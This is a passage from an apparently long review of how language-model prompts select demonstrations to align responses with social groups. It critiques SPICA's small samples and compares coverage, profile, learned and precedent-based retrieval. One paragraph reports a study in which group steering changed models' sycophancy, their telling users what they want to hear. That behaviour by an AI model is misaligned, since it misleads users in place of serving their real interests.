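| Contrasting instructions | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| One positive response | −0.04 | −0.06 |
| Contrasting responses | +0.10 | −0.04 |

With GPT-4o, demonstrations with contrasting responses scored highest (p = 0.030). Standard demonstrations, which show a single good response, scored slightly below no demonstrations, and adding a rejected response to them raised the score by 0.14 points. *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning* (Cho, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) also reports that rejected examples, together with explanations, helped models learn a user's writing style and rely less on stock formal phrases.

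The groups reacted differently to some formats. Contrasting instructions, for example, scored −0.20 among non-religious Democrats and +0.18 among religious Republicans. With Llama-3, no format made a significant difference. Chen and colleagues suspect that a model with 8 billion parameters is too small to generalize well from demonstrations, but they could not run the 70-billion-parameter version reliably on their hardware.

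### The final test

The final test used the 75 queries that the team had held back, and 120 new participants. It compared the control response with three ways of building a prompt:

- similarity-only selection, showing one positive response per scenario;
- group-informed retrieval, showing one positive instruction;
- group-informed retrieval, showing contrasting responses.

With GPT-4o, these scored +0.019, +0.019 and +0.072 on average. The differences were not significant over all groups together. The results for each group were less uniform:

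| Group (GPT-4o) | Similarity-only, positive response | Group-informed, positive instruction | Group-informed, contrasting responses | Last column minus similarity-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious Democrats | +0.113 | +0.200 | +0.100 | −0.01 |
| Non-religious Democrats | +0.127 | −0.067 | +0.047 | −0.08 |
| Religious Republicans | −0.074 | −0.059 | +0.089 | +0.16 |
| Non-religious Republicans | −0.111 | −0.007 | +0.052 | +0.16 |

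Both Republican groups rated the contrasting version about 0.16 points higher than similarity-only selection (p = 0.051 for the religious group and 0.044 for the non-religious one). Both Democratic groups rated it slightly lower.

These figures come from very few people. About a third of the participants rated responses aligned to all groups at once, and the rest were divided between two models and four groups. The published averages match 10 raters in each Democratic group and nine in each Republican one, with 15 queries per person, which would give 570 ratings of each version of GPT-4o. The overall lead of 0.053 would then be a total of 30 points, equivalent to raising one rating in 19 by one step. The gain in each Republican group would be 22 points over 135 ratings.

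Llama-3 did worse than its control response with similarity-only selection (−0.051) and positive instructions (−0.111), and about the same with contrasting responses (+0.005). Again, none of these differences was significant. Contrasting responses still scored 0.056 higher than similarity-only selection, a gap about as large as with GPT-4o.

### Retrieval or format?

The winning prompt had different scenarios from the similarity-only prompt and also showed a rejected response with each. Using a single positive response for the baseline is defensible because earlier systems worked that way. But in the format test, GPT-4o scored lowest with the baseline's format and highest with the winning prompt's format.

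The change in format could by itself account for the Republican gains. In the format test, which kept the retrieval method the same, switching from a positive response to contrasting ones raised GPT-4o's scores by 0.15 among religious Republicans and 0.20 among non-religious ones. Both groups gained a similar amount, 0.16, in the final test. The same switch raised the Democrats' scores by 0.13 and 0.09, yet they gained nothing in the final test. The samples are too small to conclude that group-informed retrieval made responses worse for Democrats, as these numbers would suggest if taken literally.

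The positive-instruction result is also evidence against retrieval as the explanation. That version used group-informed retrieval and the second-best format, yet it scored exactly the same as similarity-only selection. The Llama-3 results are slightly better evidence for retrieval. Llama-3's scores for contrasting and positive responses had differed by only 0.02, so format is a less obvious explanation for its lead of 0.056.

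Separating the two effects would take a test with all four combinations. The final test filled in two of them:

| Average score with GPT-4o | Positive response | Contrasting responses |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity-only selection | +0.019 | no result |
| Group-informed retrieval | no result | +0.072 |

With all four cells, comparing the rows would show the effect of retrieval, and comparing the columns would show the effect of format. The test would also show whether the two work best together, which is plausible because group-informed retrieval is supposed to favor scenarios with a clear best and worst response, and these make good contrasting demonstrations. Each participant would rate four responses and a control, the same number as in the format test. The team has published its code and data, so the test would not need a new bank.

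Such a test would need more people, though. Chen and colleagues ran both of the chosen group-informed prompts in the format test and the final test, with each model and for both separate and pooled groups. Between the two tests, the eight scores changed by 0.07 on average, more than the 0.053 difference at issue. The p-value for non-religious Republicans gives a rough idea of how much ratings vary. If the other groups are similar, a study would need something like 120 to 160 people per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.053, compared with the 38 in the final test.

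For comparison, Ali, Zhao and colleagues collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany for *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, which studied models aligned with different social groups. The study shows that samples of this size are feasible, but it did not test scenario retrieval.

### Whether the gains were fairer

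Chen and colleagues put more weight on how the gains were distributed than on the average gain. With similarity-only selection, Democrats liked GPT-4o's responses better than the control and Republicans liked them less. The gap between non-religious Republicans and the Democratic groups was significant (p = 0.031 and 0.049). With group-informed retrieval and contrasting responses, all four groups preferred the aligned responses, with no significant differences between groups. Citing earlier research that many language models favor liberal values, they conclude that their method mainly helped groups that models usually serve badly.

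That hypothesis is reasonable, since demonstrations could help a group whose preferences differ from the model's defaults much more than one whose preferences already match them. But the evidence for it is weak. The gap closed partly because the Democrats' scores fell, and with nine or ten people per group, a real difference could easily go undetected.

The pattern did not appear in the team's other results either. In the format test, scores with the same retrieval method, format and model were uneven, at +0.03 and +0.02 among Democrats and +0.19 and +0.16 among Republicans. In the final test, the positive-instruction version ranged from −0.07 to +0.20 across groups, a spread at least as wide as under similarity-only selection. With Llama-3, non-religious Democrats gained most from the contrasting version, at 0.18, while non-religious Republicans gained 0.02.

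Running several tests also raises the chance of a false positive. If a method had no effect, four independent tests would have about a 19% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05, and eight tests (four groups with two models) about 34%. A common correction for four tests requires a p-value below 0.0125, and both Republican results are well above that. The p-values may also be too low if the calculation treated each person's 15 ratings as independent. A larger study could specify the two Republican groups in advance and test only those.

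### One pooled group

To test how a model does when it has to serve all four groups at once, Chen and colleagues merged the groups' ratings and used them to choose and label the demonstrations. A separate set of participants from all four groups rated the resulting responses. By the same calculation as before, 23 people rated GPT-4o and 21 rated Llama-3.

| Version in the final test | GPT-4o, own group | GPT-4o, pooled | Llama-3, own group | Llama-3, pooled |
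|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity-only, positive response | +0.019 | +0.070 | −0.051 | +0.203 |
| Group-informed, positive instruction | +0.019 | +0.110 | −0.111 | +0.060 |
| Group-informed, contrasting responses | +0.072 | +0.052 | +0.005 | +0.156 |

For the pooled group, similarity-only selection was largely sufficient. With GPT-4o it scored slightly higher than the contrasting version, and with Llama-3 it scored highest of the three. The format mattered more than the retrieval method. GPT-4o did better with instructions than with example responses, as it had in the pooled part of the format test. In that test, instructions scored about +0.2 and responses about zero. Chen and colleagues had expected little benefit from group-informed retrieval here, because a group made up of everyone has few shared norms to find. They also expect less benefit for any loosely connected group.

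They conclude that pooled examples suit divergent groups less well than a group's own examples, but their results don't really support this. In five of the six comparisons, pooled responses scored higher relative to the control than responses aligned to the raters' own group. Different people rated the two kinds of response, so this is only weak evidence against the conclusion. One possible reason for the result is that the pooled demonstrations labeled the preferred response more reliably, since eight people had rated each pooled scenario and only two had rated it for a single group.

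The pooled results also cast doubt on retrieval error as a measure of response quality. With Llama-3, group-informed retrieval reduced the pooled error from 1.594 to 1.404, but the final score was lower with either format than under similarity-only selection. The results for separate groups show no clear link between error and ratings either. Non-religious Democrats had the smallest reduction in error with Llama-3 and the largest gain in ratings. The method's weights depend on the assumption that lower retrieval error leads to better responses, which these tests do not support.

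### Moving toward a group

GPT-4o and Llama-3 both date from 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison on newer models. Wu and Bodhwani's survey, which covers work up to mid-October 2026, classes *SPICA* as a method for steering toward subgroups but lists no replication. Current models may well follow demonstrations better than Llama-3 8B did. It is harder to guess whether they would benefit more from group-informed retrieval, since a stronger model might also make better use of examples chosen only for similarity.

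Wu and Bodhwani warn against confusing responsiveness with fidelity. A model is responsive if its output changes when a prompt describes or illustrates a group, and faithful if it changes toward what members of the group actually prefer. They suggest measuring

$$\Delta_g = D(P_0, H_g) - D(P_g, H_g),$$

where $H_g$ is the distribution of the group's own answers, $P_0$ is the model's distribution without any steering, $P_g$ is its distribution when steered toward the group, and $D$ is a measure of distance. A positive value means that steering brought the model closer to the group.

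Suppose 70% of a group want a model to decline a certain kind of question and 30% want its opinion. Without demonstrations, the model declines 20% of the time, a distance of 0.5 from the group's preferences. If demonstrations make it decline 60% of the time, the distance falls to 0.1 and $\Delta_g$ is 0.4. If they make it decline every time, the distance is 0.3 and $\Delta_g$ is still positive, at 0.2, even though the model never gives the opinion that 30% of the group want.

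*SPICA*'s final test is a better measure of fidelity than a check for changed output, because members of each group judged the responses, and their ratings had not shaped the demonstrations. But nobody rated the responses meant for a different group. If religious Republicans liked the responses aligned to non-religious Democrats as much as those aligned to their own group, the gains would come from demonstrations in general and not from matching the group. Participants could settle this by also rating another group's responses in the same session.

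Wu and Bodhwani recommend two further checks that would suit a scenario bank: rewording the steering prompt to see whether the effect survives, and including questions on which groups hardly differ. A faithful model should give every group much the same answer to those questions, and a model that produces a false difference is exaggerating a stereotype. Wu and Bodhwani also ask researchers to report the uncertainty and the number of people in each subgroup, which would have made the limits of the Republican results much easier to see.

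Ratings of appropriateness can also miss side effects. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) studied newer small models steered toward demographic groups by prompting or training. The intended gains varied by group, as did changes in sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The changes in sycophancy appeared on questions unrelated to the steering. *SPICA*'s participants rated only responses to the kind of query the bank covers, so its tests could not have detected such changes.

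### Differences between individuals

A model can match a group better on average while treating its members as more alike than they are. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, using 1,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. Seven models answered 55 of the survey's questions, first with no information about the respondent and then with a profile listing attributes such as age, education and occupation. For each person, the researchers correlated the model's answers with the person's own.

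Profiles raised the average correlation for five of the seven models, with GPT-5.1's rising from 0.584 to 0.613. But for an average of 80.8% of people, GPT-5.1's answers were closer to the center of their demographic group than their own answers were. When the researchers replaced the model's answers with those of another member of the same group, the figure was about 50%. Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model, became less accurate with profiles, though its answers were still closer to the group's center for 69.4% of people, so a pull toward the center does not always improve accuracy.

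The 80.8% measures how much individual variation disappears, but some of that loss is unavoidable when a model knows only a few demographic facts about a person. The model can hardly do better than guess near the middle of the group, and one that always guessed the exact middle would score almost 100%.

Zhong and colleagues also tried replacing the profile with a conversation, which lowered GPT-5.1's rate to 32.4%. They take this as a sign that conversations preserve individual differences better, and in a check on 80 real PRISM conversations, three of four models also moved away from the group centers. However, although GPT-5.1's answers moved away from the group's center, they did not get closer to the person's own. Their correlation with people's own answers was 0.539 or 0.574, depending on the topic of the conversation, and both figures are lower than with a profile or with no information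 at all.

A scenario bank doesn't put a demographic label in the prompt, so these results may not apply to it directly, but there are reasons to expect a similar effect. The ranking rewards agreement and the demonstrations follow the group's average, so a dissenter like B2 would have little influence on the prompt. Zhong and colleagues found in a small experiment that adding value statements from the survey to a profile raised GPT-5.1's rate from 81.4% to 93.3%. Demonstrations of a group's shared values could have the same effect, but nobody has tested this.

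*SPICA*'s tests recorded who gave each rating, so the data could be used to count how many people in a group preferred the aligned responses and how many preferred the control. An average gain of 0.05 among nine non-religious Republicans could mean that nearly all of them rated the aligned responses slightly higher, or that five rated them a good deal higher and four rated them lower.

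## Selecting examples by topic coverage, personal profile or measured usefulness

Besides agreement and strength of preference, researchers have used other alternatives to text similarity, choosing demonstrations by how well they cover a query's topics, whose views they record, or how much they improve the output in trials. Most of this work used tasks with a right answer, such as medical exam questions, or a clear criterion for success, such as a robot putting a bottle on a rack. Only ValuesRAG, which retrieves summaries of people's values, tested value alignment, and it had no text-similarity baseline.

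### Near-duplicates and the missing value

The examples nearest to a query are often close to one another. Suppose a user writes, "My mother has dementia and wants to keep driving. Should I take away her keys?" The prompt has room for three of the five scenarios below (the numbers are invented). The last two columns show how strongly each scenario, together with its best-rated response, involves two values.

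| | Stored query | Similarity to new query | Similarity to scenario 1 | Safety | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | My father has dementia and still drives. Should I hide his keys? | 0.90 | | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 2 | Should I stop my grandmother, who has dementia, from driving? | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 3 | My mother is getting forgetful. Should I sell her car? | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
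| 4 | My father has fallen twice but wants to go on living alone. Should I make him move? | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 5 | My daughter is learning to drive. Which car should I buy her? | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Selecting by similarity alone picks scenarios 1, 2 and 3. The prompt then contains three examples about keeping a relative safe and almost nothing about the mother's wish to decide for herself.

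A coverage rule first scores the new query's needs, say 0.9 for safety and 0.8 for independence. It multiplies each need by a scenario's coverage of it and adds the results. Scenario 1 comes first with 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.89. After that, the rule counts only coverage that the prompt doesn't already have. Scenario 2 adds nothing, scenario 3 adds 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and scenario 4 adds 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so scenario 4 comes second and brings in independence, the competing value. None of the remaining scenarios would add coverage, so the third place goes to scenario 2 on similarity.

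A simpler remedy needs no value scores. Kapuriya, Kaushik and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Role of Diversity in Example Selection for In-Context Learning*, apply maximal marginal relevance, a technique from document search that dates from 1998. It takes a shortlist of the most similar examples, three times as many as the prompt needs, and picks from it one at a time. Each candidate $u$ gets the score

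$$\alpha \, \text{sim}(x, u) - (1 - \alpha) \max_{s \in S} \text{sim}(u, s),$$

where $x$ is the new query, $S$ is the set of examples already chosen, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between relevance and variety. With $\alpha = 0.6$, scenario 5 scores 0.232 in the second round, scenario 4 scores 0.200, and the near-duplicates score about 0.15. The formula rewards any difference, relevant or not, so advice on buying a car gets in ahead of the father who wants to live alone. With $\alpha = 0.8$, the choice goes back to scenarios 1, 2 and 3.

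Kapuriya and colleagues compared this method with similarity alone in 24 combinations of model, task and similarity measure. All the tasks were classification tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence is grammatical. Variety improved the score in 15 combinations, made no difference in two and lowered it in seven. Only six of the improvements were statistically significant. Variety tended to help when the prompt had seven or more examples.

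Whether variety helps also depends on the task, as Xiao, Zhao and Huang (2025) found in *The Role of Diversity in In-Context Learning for Large Language Models*. With four examples, the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 judged the sentiment of film reviews best when given the nearest examples (94.1%, against 92.8% with a mix of similarity and variety). For turning geography questions into database queries, the mix did much better, at 71.1% against 62.8%. On a reading comprehension test, even random examples beat the nearest ones, by 76.0% to 73.5%. Variety was also more useful when the queries came from a different source than the examples. This is likely with a small scenario bank, where even the nearest scenario may be about something else.

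When examples concern values, varying them risks including preferred responses that seem to conflict, a problem these tasks don't show. Mahbub and colleagues found that demonstrations worked less well when their labels were inconsistent. If a group wants the model to recommend taking the keys but to stay neutral about the father's home, scenarios 1 and 4 together could obscure what the group prefers. A coverage rule for a bank should therefore require variety in the values at stake and preferred responses that still form a pattern.

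### Covering the topics a query needs

Kweon, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning*, developed the full version of the coverage rule, called TopicK. It works in five steps:

1. Software extracts a list of topics from the stored examples. For each example, a search proposes up to 20 topics, and GPT-4o picks the central ones and adds any that are missing.
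2. A small neural network learns to predict topics from an embedding. It gives any text a score from 0 to 1 for each topic.
3. The target model answers the stored questions without demonstrations. Its accuracy on the questions about a topic serves as an estimate of how well it knows that topic.
4. For a new query, each stored example gets a relevance score, to which the system adds a weighted cosine similarity.
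5. The system picks the highest-scoring example, recalculates what the remaining ones would add, and repeats until the prompt is full.

The relevance score in step 4 is

$$r(x, x') = \sum_{t} \frac{n_t(x) \, c_t(x')}{m_t},$$

where $n_t(x)$ is how much the query needs topic $t$, $c_t(x')$ is how well the stored example covers it, and $m_t$ is the model's knowledge of it. Dividing by $m_t$ gives more weight to topics that the model knows poorly.

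In one illustration from Kweon and colleagues, the question is what to call organisms that mainly eat plants. The first example chosen is about carnivores, which leaves omnivores and herbivores uncovered. These topics are about equally important to the question (0.90 for omnivores and 0.87 for herbivores), but the model's knowledge score is lower for herbivores (0.75) than for omnivores (0.85), so the next example is about herbivores.

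Kweon and colleagues tested TopicK on six sets of questions covering common sense, science, medicine, law, and whether one text supports another. With eight examples and the 8-billion-parameter Llama, it beat similarity-only selection on all six, by 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points. On the medical questions, accuracy rose from 67.9% to 70.2%. Among the closed models tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite gained the most, going from 77.5% to 84.2% on one of the sets about whether one text supports another.

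Much of the improvement comes from the rule against covering the same topic twice. When Kweon and colleagues removed it, a 1-billion-parameter Llama's score on the medical questions fell from 41.8% to 40.1%, close to the 39.8% it got with similarity alone. Removing the estimate of the model's knowledge also lowered scores by between one and two points on each of the three sets they checked.

These results are good evidence that redundancy wastes prompt space when the examples supply facts. Demonstrations in a scenario bank are instead meant to show what a group prefers. Two near-duplicates might even be useful there, because a preference that appears twice looks less accidental.

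### Retrieving people instead of queries

*ValuesRAG* (Seo, Yuan and Bu, 2025) retrieves profiles of people who took part in the World Values Survey, in which 97,221 respondents from around the world answered questions about religion, politics, trust and family. For each respondent, a language model summarizes the answers to 207 questions by topic, then condenses these summaries into a single paragraph. It also writes a short demographic description covering details such as country, age, education and social class.

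To predict how a new person would answer a question, the system embeds that person's demographic description and finds the 100 respondents whose descriptions are most similar. A second model reranks them and keeps three. The system puts their descriptions and values into the prompt and instructs the model to work out which of the three most resembles the new person and answer accordingly.

Retrieval does not use the text of the question, so the prompt contains the same three people for every question a given person is asked.

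Seo and colleagues tested the method on six other surveys, from Europe, the United States, China, India, Latin America and Africa. They reduced each answer to agreement or disagreement, so random guessing would be right half the time.

| What the prompt contained | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 49.7% | 51.1% |
| Five random examples | 51.2% | 51.5% |
| The person's demographic description | 57.6% | 56.5% |
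| The description and five random examples | 57.2% | 56.6% |
| ValuesRAG, three retrieved people | 62.0% | 59.8% |

The gain over the demographic description alone is 4.3 points for GPT-4o mini and 3.2 for Gemini, from a low base. The examples in the comparison were random, so the test can't show whether choosing people by profile works better than choosing examples by text. A fair baseline would have retrieved survey questions similar to the new one, along with answers from people in the same country.

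In another experiment, Seo and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a summary of a respondent's own values and asked it to predict that person's answers to questions the summary had not used. It was right 68.9% of the time, compared with 67.5% when it had only the demographic description, which suggests that the summaries leave out a lot. If a summary of a person's own answers adds so little, summaries of three similar strangers are unlikely to add much more. The larger gain on the regional surveys may come partly from information about the country that the model would otherwise lack.

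People with similar profiles can hold different values. For a 63-year-old married Protestant in the United States, the system retrieved profiles of a divorced 60-year-old man with progressive politics and a married 63-year-old man with moderate politics. Seo and colleagues think this variety protects against stereotypes, but they warn that retrieval by demographics is a form of profiling and could reinforce the boundaries between groups.

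### Measuring which examples help

A third approach is to test how much each example helps the model. In *Learning To Retrieve Prompts for In-Context Learning*, Rubin, Herzig and Berant (2021) found 50 candidate examples for each training query $x$ with a known correct output $y$. They measured the probability a language model assigned to $y$ when given each candidate, then trained an encoder to place queries close to the five most helpful candidates and far from the five least helpful. Once trained, the encoder retrieves examples about as fast as an ordinary similarity search.

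The tasks were to translate requests such as "call Zoey's wife" into formal commands. On the three datasets, 21.6%, 48.7% and 43.6% of translations were correct when general-purpose embeddings selected the examples, and 31.9%, 64.2% and 54.3% when the trained encoder did. *Learning to Retrieve In-Context Examples for Large Language Models* (2023) added a reward model that learns from the language model's feedback and then trains the retriever.

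Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Is Not Useful*, applied the idea to a simulated robot arm. The model that controls the arm receives recordings of successful attempts as its demonstrations. Each task had 20 recordings, and the team wanted to know which five to make available. They measured the usefulness of each recording in three steps:

1. Draw 60 random sets of five recordings, and let the robot attempt the task ten times with each set.
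2. Use a regression to estimate how much each recording's presence raises or lowers the success rate.
3. Keep the five recordings with the highest estimates, and test them from starting positions that the first two steps did not use.

Over 19 tasks, with 760 attempts per method, the robot succeeded 66.4% of the time with the most useful recordings, 55.7% with those that looked most like the starting scene, and 55.5% with random ones. The least useful recordings gave 43.8%. In one task, the recording most similar to the scene ranked 19th of 20 for usefulness, although Li and colleagues caution that the ranks of single recordings are very noisy.

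The tie between similarity and random choice is only weak evidence against selecting by similarity, because all 20 recordings showed the right task and so the most important selection had already been made. Replacing a task's recordings with those of another task cut success from 26.2% to 0.6% on eight tasks the model had not been trained on. Similarity is good at preventing that mistake when the tasks have different scenes. In a mixed pool of recordings from two such tasks, the five nearest all belonged to the right task, but only about half did when the tasks shared a scene and differed only in the goal. A scenario bank would have the same problem with the near-identical variants of the mobile game question.

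The advantage of measured usefulness also disappeared when the robot could draw on ten recordings instead of five. The study covers only one version of one model. Three other versions could not be used because they did no better with recordings of the right task than with recordings of the wrong one.

### What a bank would have to store

All of these methods need something that a bank of queries, responses and ratings doesn't automatically contain.

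| Method | Additional records | Main cost | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity-only selection | an embedding of each query | one encoder run per query | classification, factual questions |
| Maximal marginal relevance | none beyond the embeddings | a few more comparisons per query | classification |
| Topic coverage | topic or value scores for each scenario, and the model's performance on each topic | labeling by a large model, and a test run of the target model | factual questions, inference between texts |
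| Profile retrieval | a demographic profile and a values summary for each rater | longer questionnaires, and several model calls per person | answers to values surveys |
| Learned retriever | the effect of each example on the probability of a correct output | thousands of model runs, then training | translation into formal commands |
| Measured usefulness | which examples each prompt contained, and how well the output did | repeated trials for every kind of task | simulated robot tasks |

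Topic coverage would require redefining what the model "knows", since a question about values has no correct answer to score. For each value, one substitute is the share of relevant scenarios in which the control response already belongs to the class the group rates highest. The rule would then favor values on which the model departs from the group. But in a small bank, a rare value may appear in only a few scenarios. If the model matched the group in 5% of them, dividing by 0.05 would multiply that value's weight by 20, so the estimate would need a lower limit.

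Profile retrieval fits the *SPICA* bank badly. The bank records only party and religious practice, so all 136 raters in a group would have identical profiles. Even with richer profiles, the chance that at least one of the three best-matched raters had rated a given query would be about 9%, because each rater saw only 15 of the 510 queries. The system would have to summarize each rater's general preferences instead, as Seo and colleagues do.

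A developer could train a retriever using ratings the bank already has, by checking whether showing the model one scenario makes it more likely to produce another scenario's best-rated response and less likely to produce the worst-rated one. Testing 50 candidate examples for each of 360 scenarios would mean checking 18,000 pairs per group. This would require no new raters, but the retriever would inherit every error in the existing ratings.

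Measuring usefulness is the most direct method, and its cost depends on who judges the outcome. Li and colleagues' procedure takes 600 attempts per task, or about 8.4 hours on a graphics processor. With human raters, a bank of 360 scenarios in 18 topics of 20 would need 18 × 600 = 10,800 rated responses for each group, or 43,200 for four groups. At the rate *SPICA* paid, about eight cents per response, that would total roughly $3,500, slightly more than *SPICA*'s raters earned for the original bank.

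That is feasible, but it would probably not be enough. The best and worst sets of recordings differed by almost 23 percentage points in the robot study, while the methods in *SPICA*'s final test differed by a few hundredths of a point on a five-point scale. Detecting such small effects would take far more ratings. On seven tasks, however, Li and colleagues achieved about two-thirds of the gain with a sixth of the attempts by trying ten random sets ten times each and keeping the best.

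### The case for similarity

Similarity-only selection requires few resources compared with other methods. It can rank a new scenario as soon as an encoder has processed the query. It can also choose scenarios for a group that nobody has surveyed, although the system still needs ratings to decide which response to show. It doesn't depend on the target model, so a developer can change models without repeating any measurements.

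Selecting the examples most similar to the query often accounts for most of the improvement over random selection. In Kweon and colleagues' largest test of whether one text supports another, the 8-billion-parameter Llama got 46.4% right with random examples, 66.3% with the nearest ones and 68.1% with TopicK. Nearly every alternative described here also uses similarity search, either to draw up a shortlist or as part of the score. When *SPICA* pooled its four groups, similarity-only selection did about as well as ranking by agreement and strength of preference.

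One study suggests that choosing examples by similarity may be especially suitable for matters of taste. Lee, Lin and Diao (2026), in *Learning to Select Visual In-Context Demonstrations*, trained a system to choose example images that help a model score a new one. With eight examples, the model's average error in guessing people's ages was 7.05 years using the trained system's choices and 7.61 years using the images most similar to the new one. For rating the attractiveness of faces on a five-point scale, the most similar images gave a much lower error, 0.40 against 0.67. They also gave better results for rating the beauty of photographs. Lee and colleagues conclude that similarity works best for subjective preferences and that trained selection works best for facts.

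This is only limited support for selecting by similarity. Each image had a single score to predict, so the study could not show whether different groups need different examples. The distinction between fact and preference is also unclear, since one of the "factual" tasks was to predict image quality scores that came from crowd workers.

The size of the bank also matters. Rubin and colleagues searched between 16,000 and 44,000 examples per dataset, so a close match was usually available. In a bank of 360 scenarios on topics from abortion to job hunting, even the nearest scenario may not be very similar to the query, in which case small differences in similarity mean little.

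A cautious design would shortlist scenarios by similarity and then use the other measures to choose among them, much as maximal marginal relevance does. This would prevent a scenario with high stability and contrast from being retrieved for unrelated queries. But it would also exclude some examples that group ratings are meant to find, such as the question about lying to a friend when a user asks about believing in God. The best length for the shortlist therefore depends on how far a group's preferences carry over from one topic to another, which a developer can check by comparing the group's ratings across topics.

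## Past decisions as precedents, and cases compared with written rules

After a similarity search produces a shortlist, someone can decide whether each stored case really applies to the new one. In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2025) built a procedure around this step, modeled on common law, where courts follow earlier decisions in cases with similar facts. A past case whose decision applies to the new case is a precedent. Chen and Zhang compared their procedure with the usual way of keeping decisions consistent, which is to write rules and ask people or models to follow them.

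### From 15 cases to one decision

The procedure has three steps:

1. An OpenAI encoder embeds the new case, and the system retrieves the 15 past cases with the highest cosine similarity.
2. A person or a language model marks each of the 15 as a precedent or as not applicable. A past case counts as a precedent if its circumstances are similar enough to support the same decision.
3. The system adopts the most common decision among the precedents. If there is a tie, the decision with the precedent closest to the new case wins.

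Chen and Zhang illustrate their tool with a comment that invites people to join a chat server for a game. Suppose a participant must decide whether to remove it, and the system retrieves the following past comments (invented for this example).

| Rank by similarity | Past comment | Past decision | Does it apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does this game have a chat server? | keep | no |
| 2 | Join my server for free prizes | remove | yes |
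| 4 | We made this game and need testers on our server | keep | yes |
| 5 | Here is the official server you asked about | keep | yes |
| 9 | Come and watch my stream tonight | remove | yes |
| 12 | Subscribe to my channel | remove | yes |
| the other nine | various comments about games | seven keep, two remove | no |

The precedents favor removal by three votes to two, so the system removes the comment. If the participant had not marked the comment about subscribing, the vote would be tied at two each, and the nearest precedent, the one about free prizes, would still decide it in favor of removal. If the system used similarity alone, all 15 cases would vote, and it would keep the comment because ten of them are "keep" decisions.

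If the participant marks nothing, the procedure treats all 15 cases as tied and adopts the decision of the nearest one. In the example, it would keep the comment because of a question about chat servers that the participant had just rejected as irrelevant. A safer design would send such a case to a person or fall back on written rules.

When a language model marks whether past decisions are relevant, each prompt contains one past case and its decision, so each new case takes 15 prompts. The model's instructions are looser than those for people. They count a past decision as relevant if the two comments have some similarities, so the model could mark cases as relevant even if they differ on the point that matters.

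### Gains over written rules

Chen and Zhang tested the procedure on two tasks. In the first, people and GPT-4 Turbo decided whether to keep or remove Reddit comments, and the correct answer was what the community's moderators had done. In the second, they rated the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5, and the correct answer was a group's average rating, rounded to a whole number. For comparison, other participants and the same model with a different prompt worked from each community's published guidelines or from a list of signs of toxicity.

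The Reddit comments came from r/Games, r/Coronavirus and r/AmItheAsshole, where users ask whether they were in the wrong in a personal conflict. The toxicity ratings came from two groups of people who had seen toxic posts, those who had also been targeted by such posts and those who had not. Chen and Zhang recruited 35 people who frequented the Reddit communities and 60 crowd workers who fit one of the two toxicity groups.

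| Group | Gain for people, in percentage points | Gain for GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, seen but not targeted | 16.7 (p = 0.010) | 23.6 (p = 0.004) |
| Toxicity, seen and targeted | 19.1 (p = 0.019) | 20.8 (p = 0.006) |
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 (p = 0.045) | 23.9 (p = 0.011) |
| r/Games | 16.0 (p = 0.029) | 32.9 (p = 0.006) |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (p = 0.721) | 10.6 (p = 0.229) |

In four of the five groups, past cases led to significantly more correct decisions than rules did, both for people and for the model. The differences were large, but the samples of people were small. Each participant judged one batch of ten cases, and Chen and Zhang aimed for three participants per batch with each method. There were three batches for r/AmItheAsshole, two for r/Games and one for r/Coronavirus. If three people took part as planned, the r/Coronavirus gain was seven more correct judgments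 out of 30, and those 30 judgments covered the same ten comments. A common correction for testing five groups requires a p-value below 0.01. Three of the model's gains meet that threshold, but none of the people's clearly does.

Part of the toxicity gain may also have little to do with reasoning from precedent. The stored cases included each group's own ratings, while both groups got the same list of rules, so the rules could not reflect differences between the groups. Averages also tend not to fall at the ends of a scale, so a procedure that can only repeat past averages has an advantage over a person who gives an individual rating, even if the person understands the post just as well.

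Chen and Zhang suggest that r/AmItheAsshole differed because its moderators are lenient. They tend to leave doubtful comments alone, including stories that may be made up, so there is less ambiguity for past cases to resolve.

### Similarity alone, and how many cases to retrieve

The paper's charts include a nearest-neighbor line, which shows the accuracy when every retrieved case counts as a precedent. Because this method selects cases by similarity alone, it is the most important comparison for a scenario bank. Chen and Zhang do not discuss or test how much the marking step improves on it. Their main results show that past decisions can work better than written rules, but not how much of the gain comes from judging which cases apply and how much from retrieving similar ones.

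They also plot an upper limit on accuracy by counting a decision as correct whenever at least one retrieved case has the right answer. With few cases retrieved, even a perfect judge would sometimes fail because none of them has the right answer. With more cases, the limit gets close to 100%. For keep-or-remove decisions, this is not very informative, because any list with at least one kept comment and one removed comment would count as correct.

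To see how many cases are needed, Chen and Zhang recalculated the decisions with only the nearest 1, 3, 5 or 10 cases. They found no consistent relationship between the number of cases and accuracy, and no significant difference between one size and the next. Accuracy leveled off at about three cases for people who had seen toxic posts without being targeted and about five for r/Coronavirus, but was still rising at ten for r/Games. Very small numbers gave erratic results, so Chen and Zhang recommend retrieving enough cases to avoid this, although no single number suited every group. In the summary at the start of their paper, they call larger numbers beneficial, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

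The recalculation also has limits. Participants saw all 15 cases when they marked the nearest three, so the other 12 may have influenced their choices. With a single case, marking has no effect, because the case's decision is used if the participant accepts the case, and the rule for an empty list gives the same decision if the participant rejects it.

### Binding and non-binding precedents

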